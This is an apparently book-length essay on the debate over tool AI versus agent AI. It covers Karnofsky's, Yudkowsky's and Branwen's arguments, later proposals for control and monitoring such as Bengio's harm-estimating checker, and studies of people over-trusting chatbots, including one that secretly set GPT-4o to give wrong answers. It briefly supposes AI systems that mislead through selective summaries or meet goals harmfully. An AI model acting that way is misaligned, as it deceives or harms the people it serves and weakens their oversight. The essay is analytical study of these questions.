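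A change in legal responsibility can give it to a company that is able to test the software, examine records from many cars and correct a fault in all of them, though the change itself doesn't protect anyone from a crash. A passenger relies on the company's work much as Pentium owners relied on other people to test their chips. She doesn't have to trust the company entirely, because the government must authorise the car first and can withdraw its approval.

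A driverless car brakes and turns before its passenger can check anything, yet she needs to know less than the supervisor of a level 2 car, or even someone following a paper map. So people don't always need to understand more when a machine acts for them. This works because almost everyone wants the same things from a car's driving, so a company and a regulator can judge it without asking her. But they can't judge whether she has entered the right address, so she has to notice that mistake herself, even if the car drives perfectly.

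## The argument over tool AI and agent AI since 2011

Since 2011, people who expect far more capable machines have argued over whether AI systems in general should only recommend actions or also carry them out. Engineers face a similar decision about how much of the driving to give a car.

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell started the argument while questioning the work of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at all kinds of mental work. The institute wanted to make sure that such a system would have goals good for humanity, and Karnofsky asked why the system had to act on any goals at all.

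### A tool reports and an agent executes

Karnofsky first worked out the idea with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. They published their call and the emails that followed as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). A year later Karnofsky explained the distinction more fully in a long critique of the institute, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part.

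On his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well, whereas an agent carries out the best action.

His example of a tool was Google Maps. Suppose a driver asks it for the fastest way to the airport, and it lists routes of 42, 47 and 55 minutes. She knows the 42-minute route passes a school that is about to let out, so she picks the 47-minute one. If the same calculation controlled her car, the car would take the 42-minute route. Because the tool displays its results, she can use knowledge that D leaves out.

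Karnofsky also sketched the idea for Tallinn as a few lines of code. The program goes through every possible action, predicts its outcome, scores that outcome against the user's goal and stores the best action so far. The last line reports the best action. To turn the program into an agent, a programmer would only have to replace "report" with "execute".

Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, which had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers during the game, but it could just as easily have shown someone its best candidates with a score for each. He therefore expected AGI to work as a tool by default. He also saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, since it would have no aim beyond the calculation and would display the result in a fixed way.

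In his emails to Tallinn, he still called such a system "enormously dangerous", because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted. He thought the danger would come mainly from greedy or malicious people.

Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn the tool into an agent by adding a main loop, a short program that repeatedly gets the best action from the tool and carries it out. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely," but doubted that sensible people would want to. He wrote that Google Maps wouldn't drive anyone's car unless the owner connected the two, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in cars that choose a route and drive it.

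Karnofsky's case for tool AI depended on the claims that calculating and acting are separate steps in software and that people would choose to keep them separate.

### What a human reader adds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered the critique in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but objected that it sounded simple and safe only because Karnofsky had described it in English instead of mathematics.

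A plan can be too complicated for anyone to verify. If IBM's chess program Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. Its users can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold into the right shape.

People don't always have to follow the reasoning to test the answer, though. Chemists could make the protein and try it on cells, much as an office manager can check a multiplication by dividing. But that might take months, and some plans, such as a government's economic reforms, can't be tested before they're carried out.

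Yudkowsky next objected that a summary of a plan could leave out effects people care about. Any large plan has so many effects that a summary has to omit most of them, and a good one omits only those the reader doesn't care about. He imagined a plan to free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A system that didn't know people valued their music might not mention that the plan would erase it.

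To write a useful summary, the system has to predict what its reader will understand and choose its words accordingly. Choosing words for their effect on a person is hard to distinguish from acting on that person. The designers also have to specify which effects count as good. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will soon die of it, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

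Finally, Yudkowsky denied that most software gives advice. A computer moves data around its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. People overlook this software because it doesn't show them anything. Its designers left people out of these decisions because human advice would have cost too much or helped too little.

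Yudkowsky had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but admitted he hadn't made "too much progress on saying it precisely". The rule for when a check is worth making gives part of the answer, since approval can protect people only from mistakes that the person approving can recognise.

### Google Maps and the Netflix Prize

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a procedure, which he applied to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises a reward. A program would work out AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would study the plan, adjust the program if the plan looked destructive, and carry out a safe plan by other means. Once the program had reliably produced safe plans, they could automate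 more of the process.

Yudkowsky replied that this wouldn't work for AIXI, which predicts only its own future inputs. It does so by combining a vast number of programs, which needn't represent the world in terms people would recognise. Its plan would be a string of output signals that couldn't be translated into English.

Karnofsky said he had chosen AIXI only because Hutter had defined it exactly. He said software developers had often solved the general problem of making a program's results understandable. A printout of Google Maps's calculations would mean nothing to him, but he could see what he needed from the route on the screen. Yudkowsky answered with the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it had recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected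 that its engineers had good ways of finding out, and neither pursued the point further.

Google Maps is an unusually favourable example for Karnofsky because its users understand roads, can see the whole route at once and learn within hours whether it was any good. Even when people can read a display, they may not check it, as the students with rigged calculators showed.

### Why people might prefer agents

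Even if tools were safer, people might not stick to them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will win because they are faster, they deliver what users want, and acting helps them learn.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person's approval takes a share h of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if the human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, a better algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

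Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a purchase and an employee takes one minute to approve it. Dropping the approval would save only a tenth of the time. A new model then prepares the purchase a hundred times faster, in 5.4 seconds, so the whole process takes 65.4 seconds. Dropping the approval would now save 92 per cent of the time and make the process about twelve times as fast. The approval still takes a minute, but the company has much more to gain by removing it.

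Branwen therefore finds the losses at Knight Capital unsurprising, since no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable if many people had to approve its orders. But Amdahl's law is an argument only against slow checks. An automatic limit on Knight's total position would have added almost nothing to the time each order took.

A person can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", players work with chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves the programs suggested. According to Branwen, by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

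Branwen returns to Karnofsky's own driving example to argue that users want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about how to drive there. This is often true, but someone choosing a school for her child may want advice because she intends to make the decision herself. Branwen also expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the spread of agents.

The argument about learning is less familiar. Branwen concludes that a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations will become more intelligent than one that only receives data. Someone who wants to know which switch controls the hall light finds out faster by flipping switches than by watching other people flip them. Similarly, researchers who can change an experiment as results come in often need far fewer participants than researchers who fix everything in advance.

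Many of these choices happen entirely inside the computer. Branwen's examples of actions include a neural network concentrating on one part of a picture and a training program picking the next example to learn from. Such choices may well make a system more capable, but they don't involve sending emails or spending money. They are a much stronger reason to build systems that direct their own calculations than to let those systems act in the world without asking.

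Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always act like a tool by only reporting. As Branwen notes, the proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. A user choosing between real systems can't assume that, and has to weigh what the agent will do when it gets this wrong.

### What became of the predictions

Karnofsky came to doubt his own argument. In September 2016 he included the risk from advanced AI in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and he gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Researchers were making rapid progress with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. This might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Neural networks had also turned out to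 be much harder to understand than he had expected. And he hadn't seen any AI researchers use his distinction between tools and agents when they criticised the idea that AGI would be dangerous. He still thought tools had some potential, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would be impractical.

Others kept looking for alternatives to the institute's idea of a single, goal-seeking machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of modelling advanced AI as one rational agent and proposed thinking of it as a comprehensive set of services.

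The first widely used language models seemed to support Karnofsky's view, because they answered questions and left people to act on the answers. In 2023 contributors to the forum LessWrong looked back at the predictions in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing these models but thought Branwen was turning out to be right, because companies were making them into agents as fast as they could. Another pointed out that ChatGPT usually followed instructions with common sense. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had worried that a machine might lack such common sense and, when told to fill a cauldron, flood the room to make sure it was full.

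Karnofsky was largely right that calculating and acting are separable, since the same language model can serve as a chatbot or as an agent. The software that runs an agent's requests is very similar to Tallinn's main loop. But this also means anyone with access to a model can fairly easily turn it into an agent, and many reasonable people have been tempted to, including Dario Amodei, who took part in the 2011 phone call and now runs Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code.

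Karnofsky hoped for a program that would score each possible action by its predicted outcome and let the user look through the scores. Such a display has mostly not appeared. A language model usually writes only its next request. It can describe alternatives if someone asks, but the description is more text from the same model, not a printout of a calculation. A user who approves the request judges it without the comparison that Google Maps provides.

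### Current positions

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the distinction new publicity in Davos in January 2026. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he says that AI is "not just another tool. It is an agent." He compares AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, a decision that a person makes with an ordinary knife.

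Harari uses "agent" differently from Karnofsky. Karnofsky calls a system an agent if it carries out the action it has calculated, while Harari emphasises that AI can learn, change and make decisions. One of Harari's examples is an AI that gives better financial advice than a human consultant. Karnofsky would call that a tool, since the client still has to move the money. Harari's knife also chooses its own purpose, whereas people who use today's agents usually set the goal and let the agent choose the means.

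Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, take nearly the opposite view. They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on earlier applicants' letters. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues accept that future systems might be agents, and that some robotics work already aims at this. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeat that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

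A system can do harm without motives of its own, even if Farrell and colleagues are right about the models. A model connected to an email account can send a message to the wrong person whether it resembles a mind or a library catalogue. Their own comparison with bureaucracies is consistent with this, since bureaucracies have no minds but still collect taxes and evict tenants. They also describe how central banks reduced the economy to a few key figures and paid little attention to housing, which helped cause the financial crisis of 2008.

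Other researchers disagree mainly about what to build. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to change society gradually, as electricity did. They think control can come from familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, and doesn't require a technical breakthrough or a person approving every step. A critic argues in *AI is not normal technology* that they are too quick to conclude that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually.

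Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that agents already work well enough. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote, which proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Reliability affects how much users have to check. If an agent always fails at the same fifth of its tasks, its users can learn to do those themselves, but if it fails at an unpredictable fifth, they have to check everything.

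Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face want a firmer limit. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Their scale runs from programs in which the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next to agents that write and run new code on their own. They oppose building agents at the top of this scale, but see a place for less autonomous ones that people can still control.

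The proposal closest to Karnofsky's original idea is the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world without acting in it. One part would develop theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer to avoid false certainty. The system could also guard other companies' agents by estimating how likely a proposed action was to cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high. This check would be fast and wouldn't depend on the agent's own account. Yudkowsky's difficulty remains, since someone must define harm well enough for the system to estimate it. The check would also protect only people whose agents used it.

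### A difference in kind or in degree?

Much of this disagreement arises because "agent" can refer to several properties at once. A system might carry out actions, choose the means to an end, have a wide range of possible actions, or produce effects before anyone has checked them. The table compares some old and new systems on each of these:

| System | Carries out actions | Chooses the means | Range of actions | Effects come before a check of that step |
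|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Heating on or off | Yes |
| Scheduled bank payment | Yes | No | One payment to one payee | Yes |
| Navigation app | No | Yes | Routes on a map | No, for the driver |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Driving | Yes |
| AI agent that asks before each step | Yes | Yes | Whatever its programs and permissions allow | No |
| AI agent that doesn't ask | Yes | Yes | Whatever its programs and permissions allow | Yes |

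Carrying out actions doesn't by itself set AI agents apart, because a thermostat does that too. It measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off to match the setting, then measures again. In the simplest way, it pursues a goal and responds to the results.

Letting software choose the means isn't new either. A scheduled payment involves no choice, but a navigation app chooses a route, and a driverless taxi also chooses when to brake and change lanes.

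Systems differ greatly in the range of actions they can take. Over ten steps, a thermostat can switch the heating on or off in 1,024 different sequences, all of which affect only the room's temperature. An agent that can call on 20 programs has about 10 trillion possible sequences over ten steps, not counting what it types into each program, and their effects may have nothing in common. This is a difference of degree, since designers can add programs one at a time. The closest thing to a sharp boundary is when an agent can write and run new programs. Its makers can then no longer list what it might do, which may be why Mitchell and colleagues draw their line there.

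The remaining difference, on which the claim under test depends, is that effects can occur before anyone checks them. This separates an agent that runs without asking from a note, a calculator or a map. But it separates a thermostat from them just as well, and Wiener was already worried about it in 1960. It also doesn't apply to every AI agent, because one that must ask before each step gives its user a chance to refuse. The same agent may run with or without asking, depending on a setting.

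Navigation apps also blur the line between tool and agent. The app is a tool for each driver, who can refuse a turn. But Branwen points out that when thousands of drivers follow the same app, it can change the traffic of a whole city, and people have accused navigation apps of making congestion worse, especially in Los Angeles. Braess's paradox is one way this can happen.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The northern route begins with its narrow road, and the southern route ends with its own. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45, or 65 minutes. Then an app finds a back street that joins the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, which is less than 45, so the app sends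 everyone along both narrow roads. Each journey now takes 40 + 40, or 80 minutes.

A driver who checked the alternatives would find that going back to her old route would take 85 minutes and conclude that the app was right. Her check lets her compare her own options, but it can't show her that everyone is worse off. The residents of the back street have 4,000 cars passing their doors, and they can't refuse the app's directions because it gives them none. The app has a large effect on them even though it takes no action itself.

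None of the four properties is unique to AI agents, so it is too strong to claim that agents differ in kind from every older machine. Agents that act without asking do differ in kind from writing, calculators and maps, but so do thermostats, for the same reason. It is newer for a machine both to choose from a very wide range of means and to carry out its choice before anyone checks.

Older machines usually lacked at least one part of that combination, and people relied on that. An engineer can test a thermostat in every condition it will operate in, and a driver can look at the road before following an app's directions. A driverless taxi only drives, so a company and a regulator can judge it on its passengers' behalf. When a general-purpose agent acts without asking, the user can't check each action beforehand, and nobody else can test every task she might give it.

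A tenant who sets her thermostat to 19 degrees knows everything it can do. If she instead tells an agent with access to her email and bank account to cut her heating bill, it might move her to a cheaper supplier, send in a meter reading or cancel the service contract on her boiler. All three would lower the bill, and she would have to think of the cancellation in advance to rule it out.

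## Chatbot answers that users cannot easily check

If the tenant asked a chatbot how to cut her heating bill, instead of giving the job to an agent, the chatbot might suggest cancelling the service contract on her boiler. It would still be a tool, like a calculator or a map, because the contract would stay in force until she cancelled it herself. She could take as long as she liked to check the advice, but to judge it she would need to know how often boilers like hers break down, what a repair costs and whether her lease requires a contract. She may have asked the chatbot because she didn't know these things.

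### How chatbots differ from calculators and navigation systems

Chatbots are a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Kelly and Burkell point out that a chatbot can take over a small part of a task, as a calculator usually does, or most of it, as a navigation system does. It can correct the spelling in a student's essay, or write the essay and leave the student to phrase the request and look for mistakes.

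Mistakes in a chatbot's answer can be hard to find without knowing the subject. Kelly and Burkell describe a student who checks an AI-written essay and removes references to works that don't exist. He can do that with a library catalogue and no understanding of the subject. To find a weak argument, he would need much of the knowledge he would have gained by writing the essay himself.

Kelly and Burkell worry most about what students will fail to learn. Schools usually teach arithmetic, a fairly simple skill, before they let pupils use calculators. A student who relies on a chatbot from an early age might never learn to weigh evidence or develop an idea. Kelly and Burkell therefore recommend that teachers delay using chatbots for complex tasks until the later years of school. Evan Risko, who helped define cognitive offloading, told TIME (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things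 we thought were cognitively ours".

There is also no procedure for testing the answers to many of the questions people ask chatbots. The office manager could divide 17,532 by 36, but the tenant cannot calculate whether to keep her contract. She can test parts of the advice, for instance by reading her lease. If those parts are right, she may trust the rest without good reason.

Chatbots state false claims in the same assured tone as true ones, so users can tell little about an answer's accuracy from its wording. A rigged calculator's wrong answers also look as neat as its right ones, but people are used to judging advice partly by how it sounds. A friend who knows little about boilers will probably hesitate or be vague, whereas a chatbot can give a precise answer that is wrong.

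Asking the same question again helps a little because a chatbot, unlike a rigged calculator, may give a different answer the second time, which would show the user that something is wrong. Two matching answers are weaker evidence that the chatbot is right, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Someone who has forgotten a word will often recognise it when a chatbot suggests it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it on figures whose total she already knows.

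### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Even when checking is easy, people may not do it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it cognitive surrender when someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast this with offloading, in which the person keeps reasoning.

They tested this with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Anyone who checks the tempting answer can reject it in a few seconds.

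In the first experiment, 121 people answered the questions alone and 238 had a chatbot on the screen, which they could use or ignore. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions chosen at random made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot got 46 per cent right. Those who had one got 71 per cent right when it was set to answer correctly and 32 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly. These scores include the questions on which they didn't consult it.

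The figure of 80 per cent probably overstates how much people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so someone who had already thought of "10 cents" would count as following its advice. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is better evidence, because who had a chatbot and when it was wrong were both set at random.

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Having the chatbot available raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong, so on these questions people would gain on average from a chatbot that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. But people's confidence was a poor guide to when to stop relying on it. Those with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without, and their confidence didn't fall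 significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but there was no reliable sign that the time limit changed how well they told good advice from bad.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, rewards and feedback reduced the problem. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. But when the chatbot was set to be wrong, they still got only 46 per cent of the questions right, compared with 64 per cent for people under the same conditions with no chatbot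 available.

Because this experiment combined money with feedback, we can't tell which of them helped. The students with rigged calculators were no more suspicious when they could win a gift card, which suggests that money alone may do little. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested rewards separately from a different kind of feedback. Their 704 participants practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some saw messages about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised scores on a later test without AI. Points for using less help had no detectable effect on either. The messages concerned people's habits rather than the accuracy of the AI's answers, so they may not help anyone spot a wrong answer.

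Across all of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, while people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to.

### Less effort but not always less time

People who use a chatbot also have to spend time reading what it writes. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people underestimate how long a task takes with a chatbot's help. The study used 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Of the 1,237 American adults who took part, 401 only predicted how long the tasks would take. The other 836 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o.

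On average, people expected the chatbot to save them about 69 seconds a task. It made no significant difference to the time they took overall, though it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. People predicted their unaided times accurately, but tasks with the chatbot took 58 seconds longer than they expected. Yu and colleagues call this a speedup illusion. Participants expected help from a highly intelligent person to save them only 17 seconds.

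The chatbot did make the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point effort scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saving effort for saving time.

In one task, participants read a logical argument about rain and sunshine and had to construct a similar one about a pot of water on a stove. People expected the chatbot to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who didn't. Its answers tended to be long and hard to follow, and people spent much more time reading and using them than writing their requests.

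Yu and colleagues counted only serious, correct answers, so their results concern speed, not accuracy. The tasks were also all short. If a chatbot did an afternoon's work in a minute, a user could spend half an hour reading the result and still save time. But she might not set aside that half hour if she expected to need only five minutes. She would then have underestimated c, the cost of checking, in the rule for when a check is worth making.

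### What students learn when a chatbot helps

An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues suggests that chatbots can keep students from learning what they would need to know to check the answers. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam with no AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

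Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same pattern outside an experiment, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program with more than four million students a year. They couldn't see who had used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and paste back the answer within seconds, but this is harder with a graph problem, which requires reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen.

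Their first set of records covered 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, college students began to spend less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters the difference grew to 27 per cent. It reached 31 per cent for high-school students and 9 per cent for middle-school students, while ten- and eleven-year-olds showed no detectable change.

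Students might have become faster for some other reason, so Rismanchian and colleagues also examined 12.2 million response times from a test that decides which mathematics course new college students take. Students who took the test unsupervised became about 12 per cent faster on word problems relative to graph problems, but supervised students did not. This difference is hard to explain unless unsupervised students had help that supervised students lacked.

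The last comparison measured what students could still do, using test questions that the program assigns at random, regardless of a student's ability. Among 6,698 supervised answers to such questions, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 per cent compared with graph problems. If 60 per cent of students had answered correctly before, about 53 per cent would do so afterwards. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, which would raise the same 60 per cent to about 74 per cent.

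A change in teaching would not easily explain why scores fell in one setting and rose in the other. But the size of the fall is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. The records of study time and the test scores also came from different groups of students, so they can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS.

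### Whether programmers understand code they did not write

Shen and Tamkin tested this kind of learning with 52 software developers, who had to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code for other programs. They randomly chose which developers could use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who used it scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, and did not finish the work significantly faster. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, enough to move a developer from the middle of the group to about the 23rd percentile. Developers who left the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to work that way and may already have differed from the others.

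That test measured what the developers had learned about the library. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people understood a program they had just produced. The 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third task without doing it. The experimenters then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had not known beforehand that they would have to find these errors.

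| Code | Share of planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5 per cent | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0 per cent | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9 per cent | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood code they had produced with the chatbot less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's code. Memory explained part of the difference between the first two. Participants said they remembered the original for 59 per cent of the errors they found in their own code, compared with 34 per cent in the code they had produced with the chatbot.

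The chatbot also cut the average time for writing the code from nearly 25 minutes to under 15. Participants then lost half a minute looking for errors, and they missed a fifth of the errors instead of about a ninth. Many programmers would accept the lost half minute, but a missed error can waste far more than the ten minutes saved.

Participants who kept more of the chatbot's code, and copied more of the task description into their requests, took longer to find each error. Participants tested the chatbot's code about as often as their own and didn't use the time they had saved for extra checking. One said of a piece of code that had passed its tests, "That's a problem for my future self." Ten admitted that they had looked over the generated code only superficially.

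Each piece of code in this experiment was a single method, a small unit that does one job. Participants looked for the errors on the same day, and the chatbot used a fairly small model. The gap might grow with larger programs, as several participants expected, or shrink if a better model wrote clearer code.

Finding an error is also not quite the same as explaining what code is for. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Nishant Balepur and colleagues that came closer to testing whether people can explain their code. Fifty-four students built a website, some with a chatbot and others with a coding agent. Those who used the agent did substantially worse at recalling their own code and saying what it was for, probably because chatbot users still have to move the code into place and run it themselves, so they see more of it.

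People who have code written for them can usually explain some of it, but less than if they had written it themselves, and even less if an agent did the work.

### Specific skills and general ability

These results don't show that AI makes people less intelligent. Cash, Kelly and colleagues' *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026) distinguishes skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. Like Bainbridge, Cash, Kelly and colleagues expect skills to fade without practice, including skills that people hand over entirely to AI.

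One study measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before the doctors had an AI system to help, they found adenomas in about 28 per cent of patients. In the three months after they got the system, they found adenomas in about 22 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, but if the doctors' skill declined, it did so within three months.

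Basic abilities seem harder to change. Years of research on "brain training" have found that people get better at the exercises they practise but not at thinking in general. Cash and colleagues infer that handing work to AI may not damage general ability much either. They acknowledge that schooling seems to raise basic abilities slightly, and leave open whether years of relying on AI could have a comparable effect. Their inference is plausible, but an ability that extra practice can't raise might still decline if people stopped using it.

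The loss of a specific skill may be what matters for checking an AI's work. A doctor with excellent attention and memory still can't correct an AI that misses an adenoma if she can no longer recognise one herself.

In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, Masley objects to the idea that whatever thinking a chatbot does leaves less for its user. He compares it to the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, and credits Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive, with the fallacy's name. People who watch a film leave the plot, music and costumes to others, and often come away with more to think about than if they had made up a story themselves. Masley uses chatbots to find sources, then reads and checks the sources himself.

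He thinks people should still do their own thinking when it builds knowledge they will need later, as with homework, and when a decision is very important and they don't fully trust the chatbot. One of his readers added that people often form their opinions by revising what they write, so a chatbot's fluent text can make them feel they understand something they haven't thought through.

Masley is right that there is no fixed stock of thinking to use up, but a person can think more than ever and still be unable to check a particular answer. A solicitor who lets a chatbot draft her leases might spend the time she saves studying tax law. She would know more law overall but might become worse at noticing a bad clause in a lease.

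### What short experiments cannot settle

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Over several months, people might learn which of a chatbot's answers to doubt, or they might come to trust all of them. A test taken on the same day also cannot show whether someone who has lost a skill could regain it with a little practice. Dolan describes one trial with a longer gap, though still a short one compared with a childhood or a career. College students who had researched a topic with a chatbot remembered less about it 45 days later than students who had studied in traditional ways.

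The ALEKS records cover years, but they don't show who used AI. A long experiment that assigned some children to grow up with chatbots and others without them would give clearer evidence, but it would be very hard to run.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Shaw and Nave made their chatbot wrong about half the time so that they could measure what people did with its mistakes. If a chatbot is wrong once in a hundred answers, checking each one is less worthwhile, but its users, like Bainbridge's operators, also get less practice at recognising mistakes. They may also learn about mistakes much later than the participants who became better at rejecting wrong answers, who found out at once whether they had been right. The tenant may discover only when the boiler breaks down that she should have kept her service contract.

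## What AI agents do in the world, and how their mistakes come to light

If the tenant asks an agent to cut her heating bill, what it can do depends on the programs it can use. An agent that can read her email but not send any could find the boiler contract but couldn't write to cancel it. So one way to learn what agents can change is to look at the programs people give them.

### A census of agents' programs

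In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, counted 177,436 such programs that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The programs all follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents from different companies use the same programs. Developers publish them in packages, so one package might contain both a program that reads a calendar and one that adds appointments to it.

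Stein used a language model to sort the programs into three groups. Perception programs read data, for example by searching the internet. Reasoning programs work on data, as a calculator does. Action programs change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 programs, and their labels matched the model's 81 per cent of the time.

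About half of the programs only perceive and 36 per cent act, but the share of monthly downloads going to programs that act rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the 16 months. Among programs from registered companies, that share rose from 21 to 71 per cent.

Much of this growth came from programs that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. It is hard to predict what such a program will do. A program built to transfer money can only do that, but one that clicks buttons in a browser might open a news story, buy a sofa or submit a tax return, depending on the page.

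Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could find download figures for only about a fifth of the packages, and a download shows that someone installed a package, not that an agent used it. Stein also counts each download as one use of every program in the package. If a calendar package has two programs that read and four that make changes, each download adds two to perception and four to action, even if an agent never uses any of them. The figures therefore show that people increasingly give agents the means to act, but not that 65 per cent of agents' steps change something. People may still limit how far an agent goes alone. In a survey that Stein cites, 68 per cent of those who had deployed agents did so, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in.

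### Which actions have serious consequences

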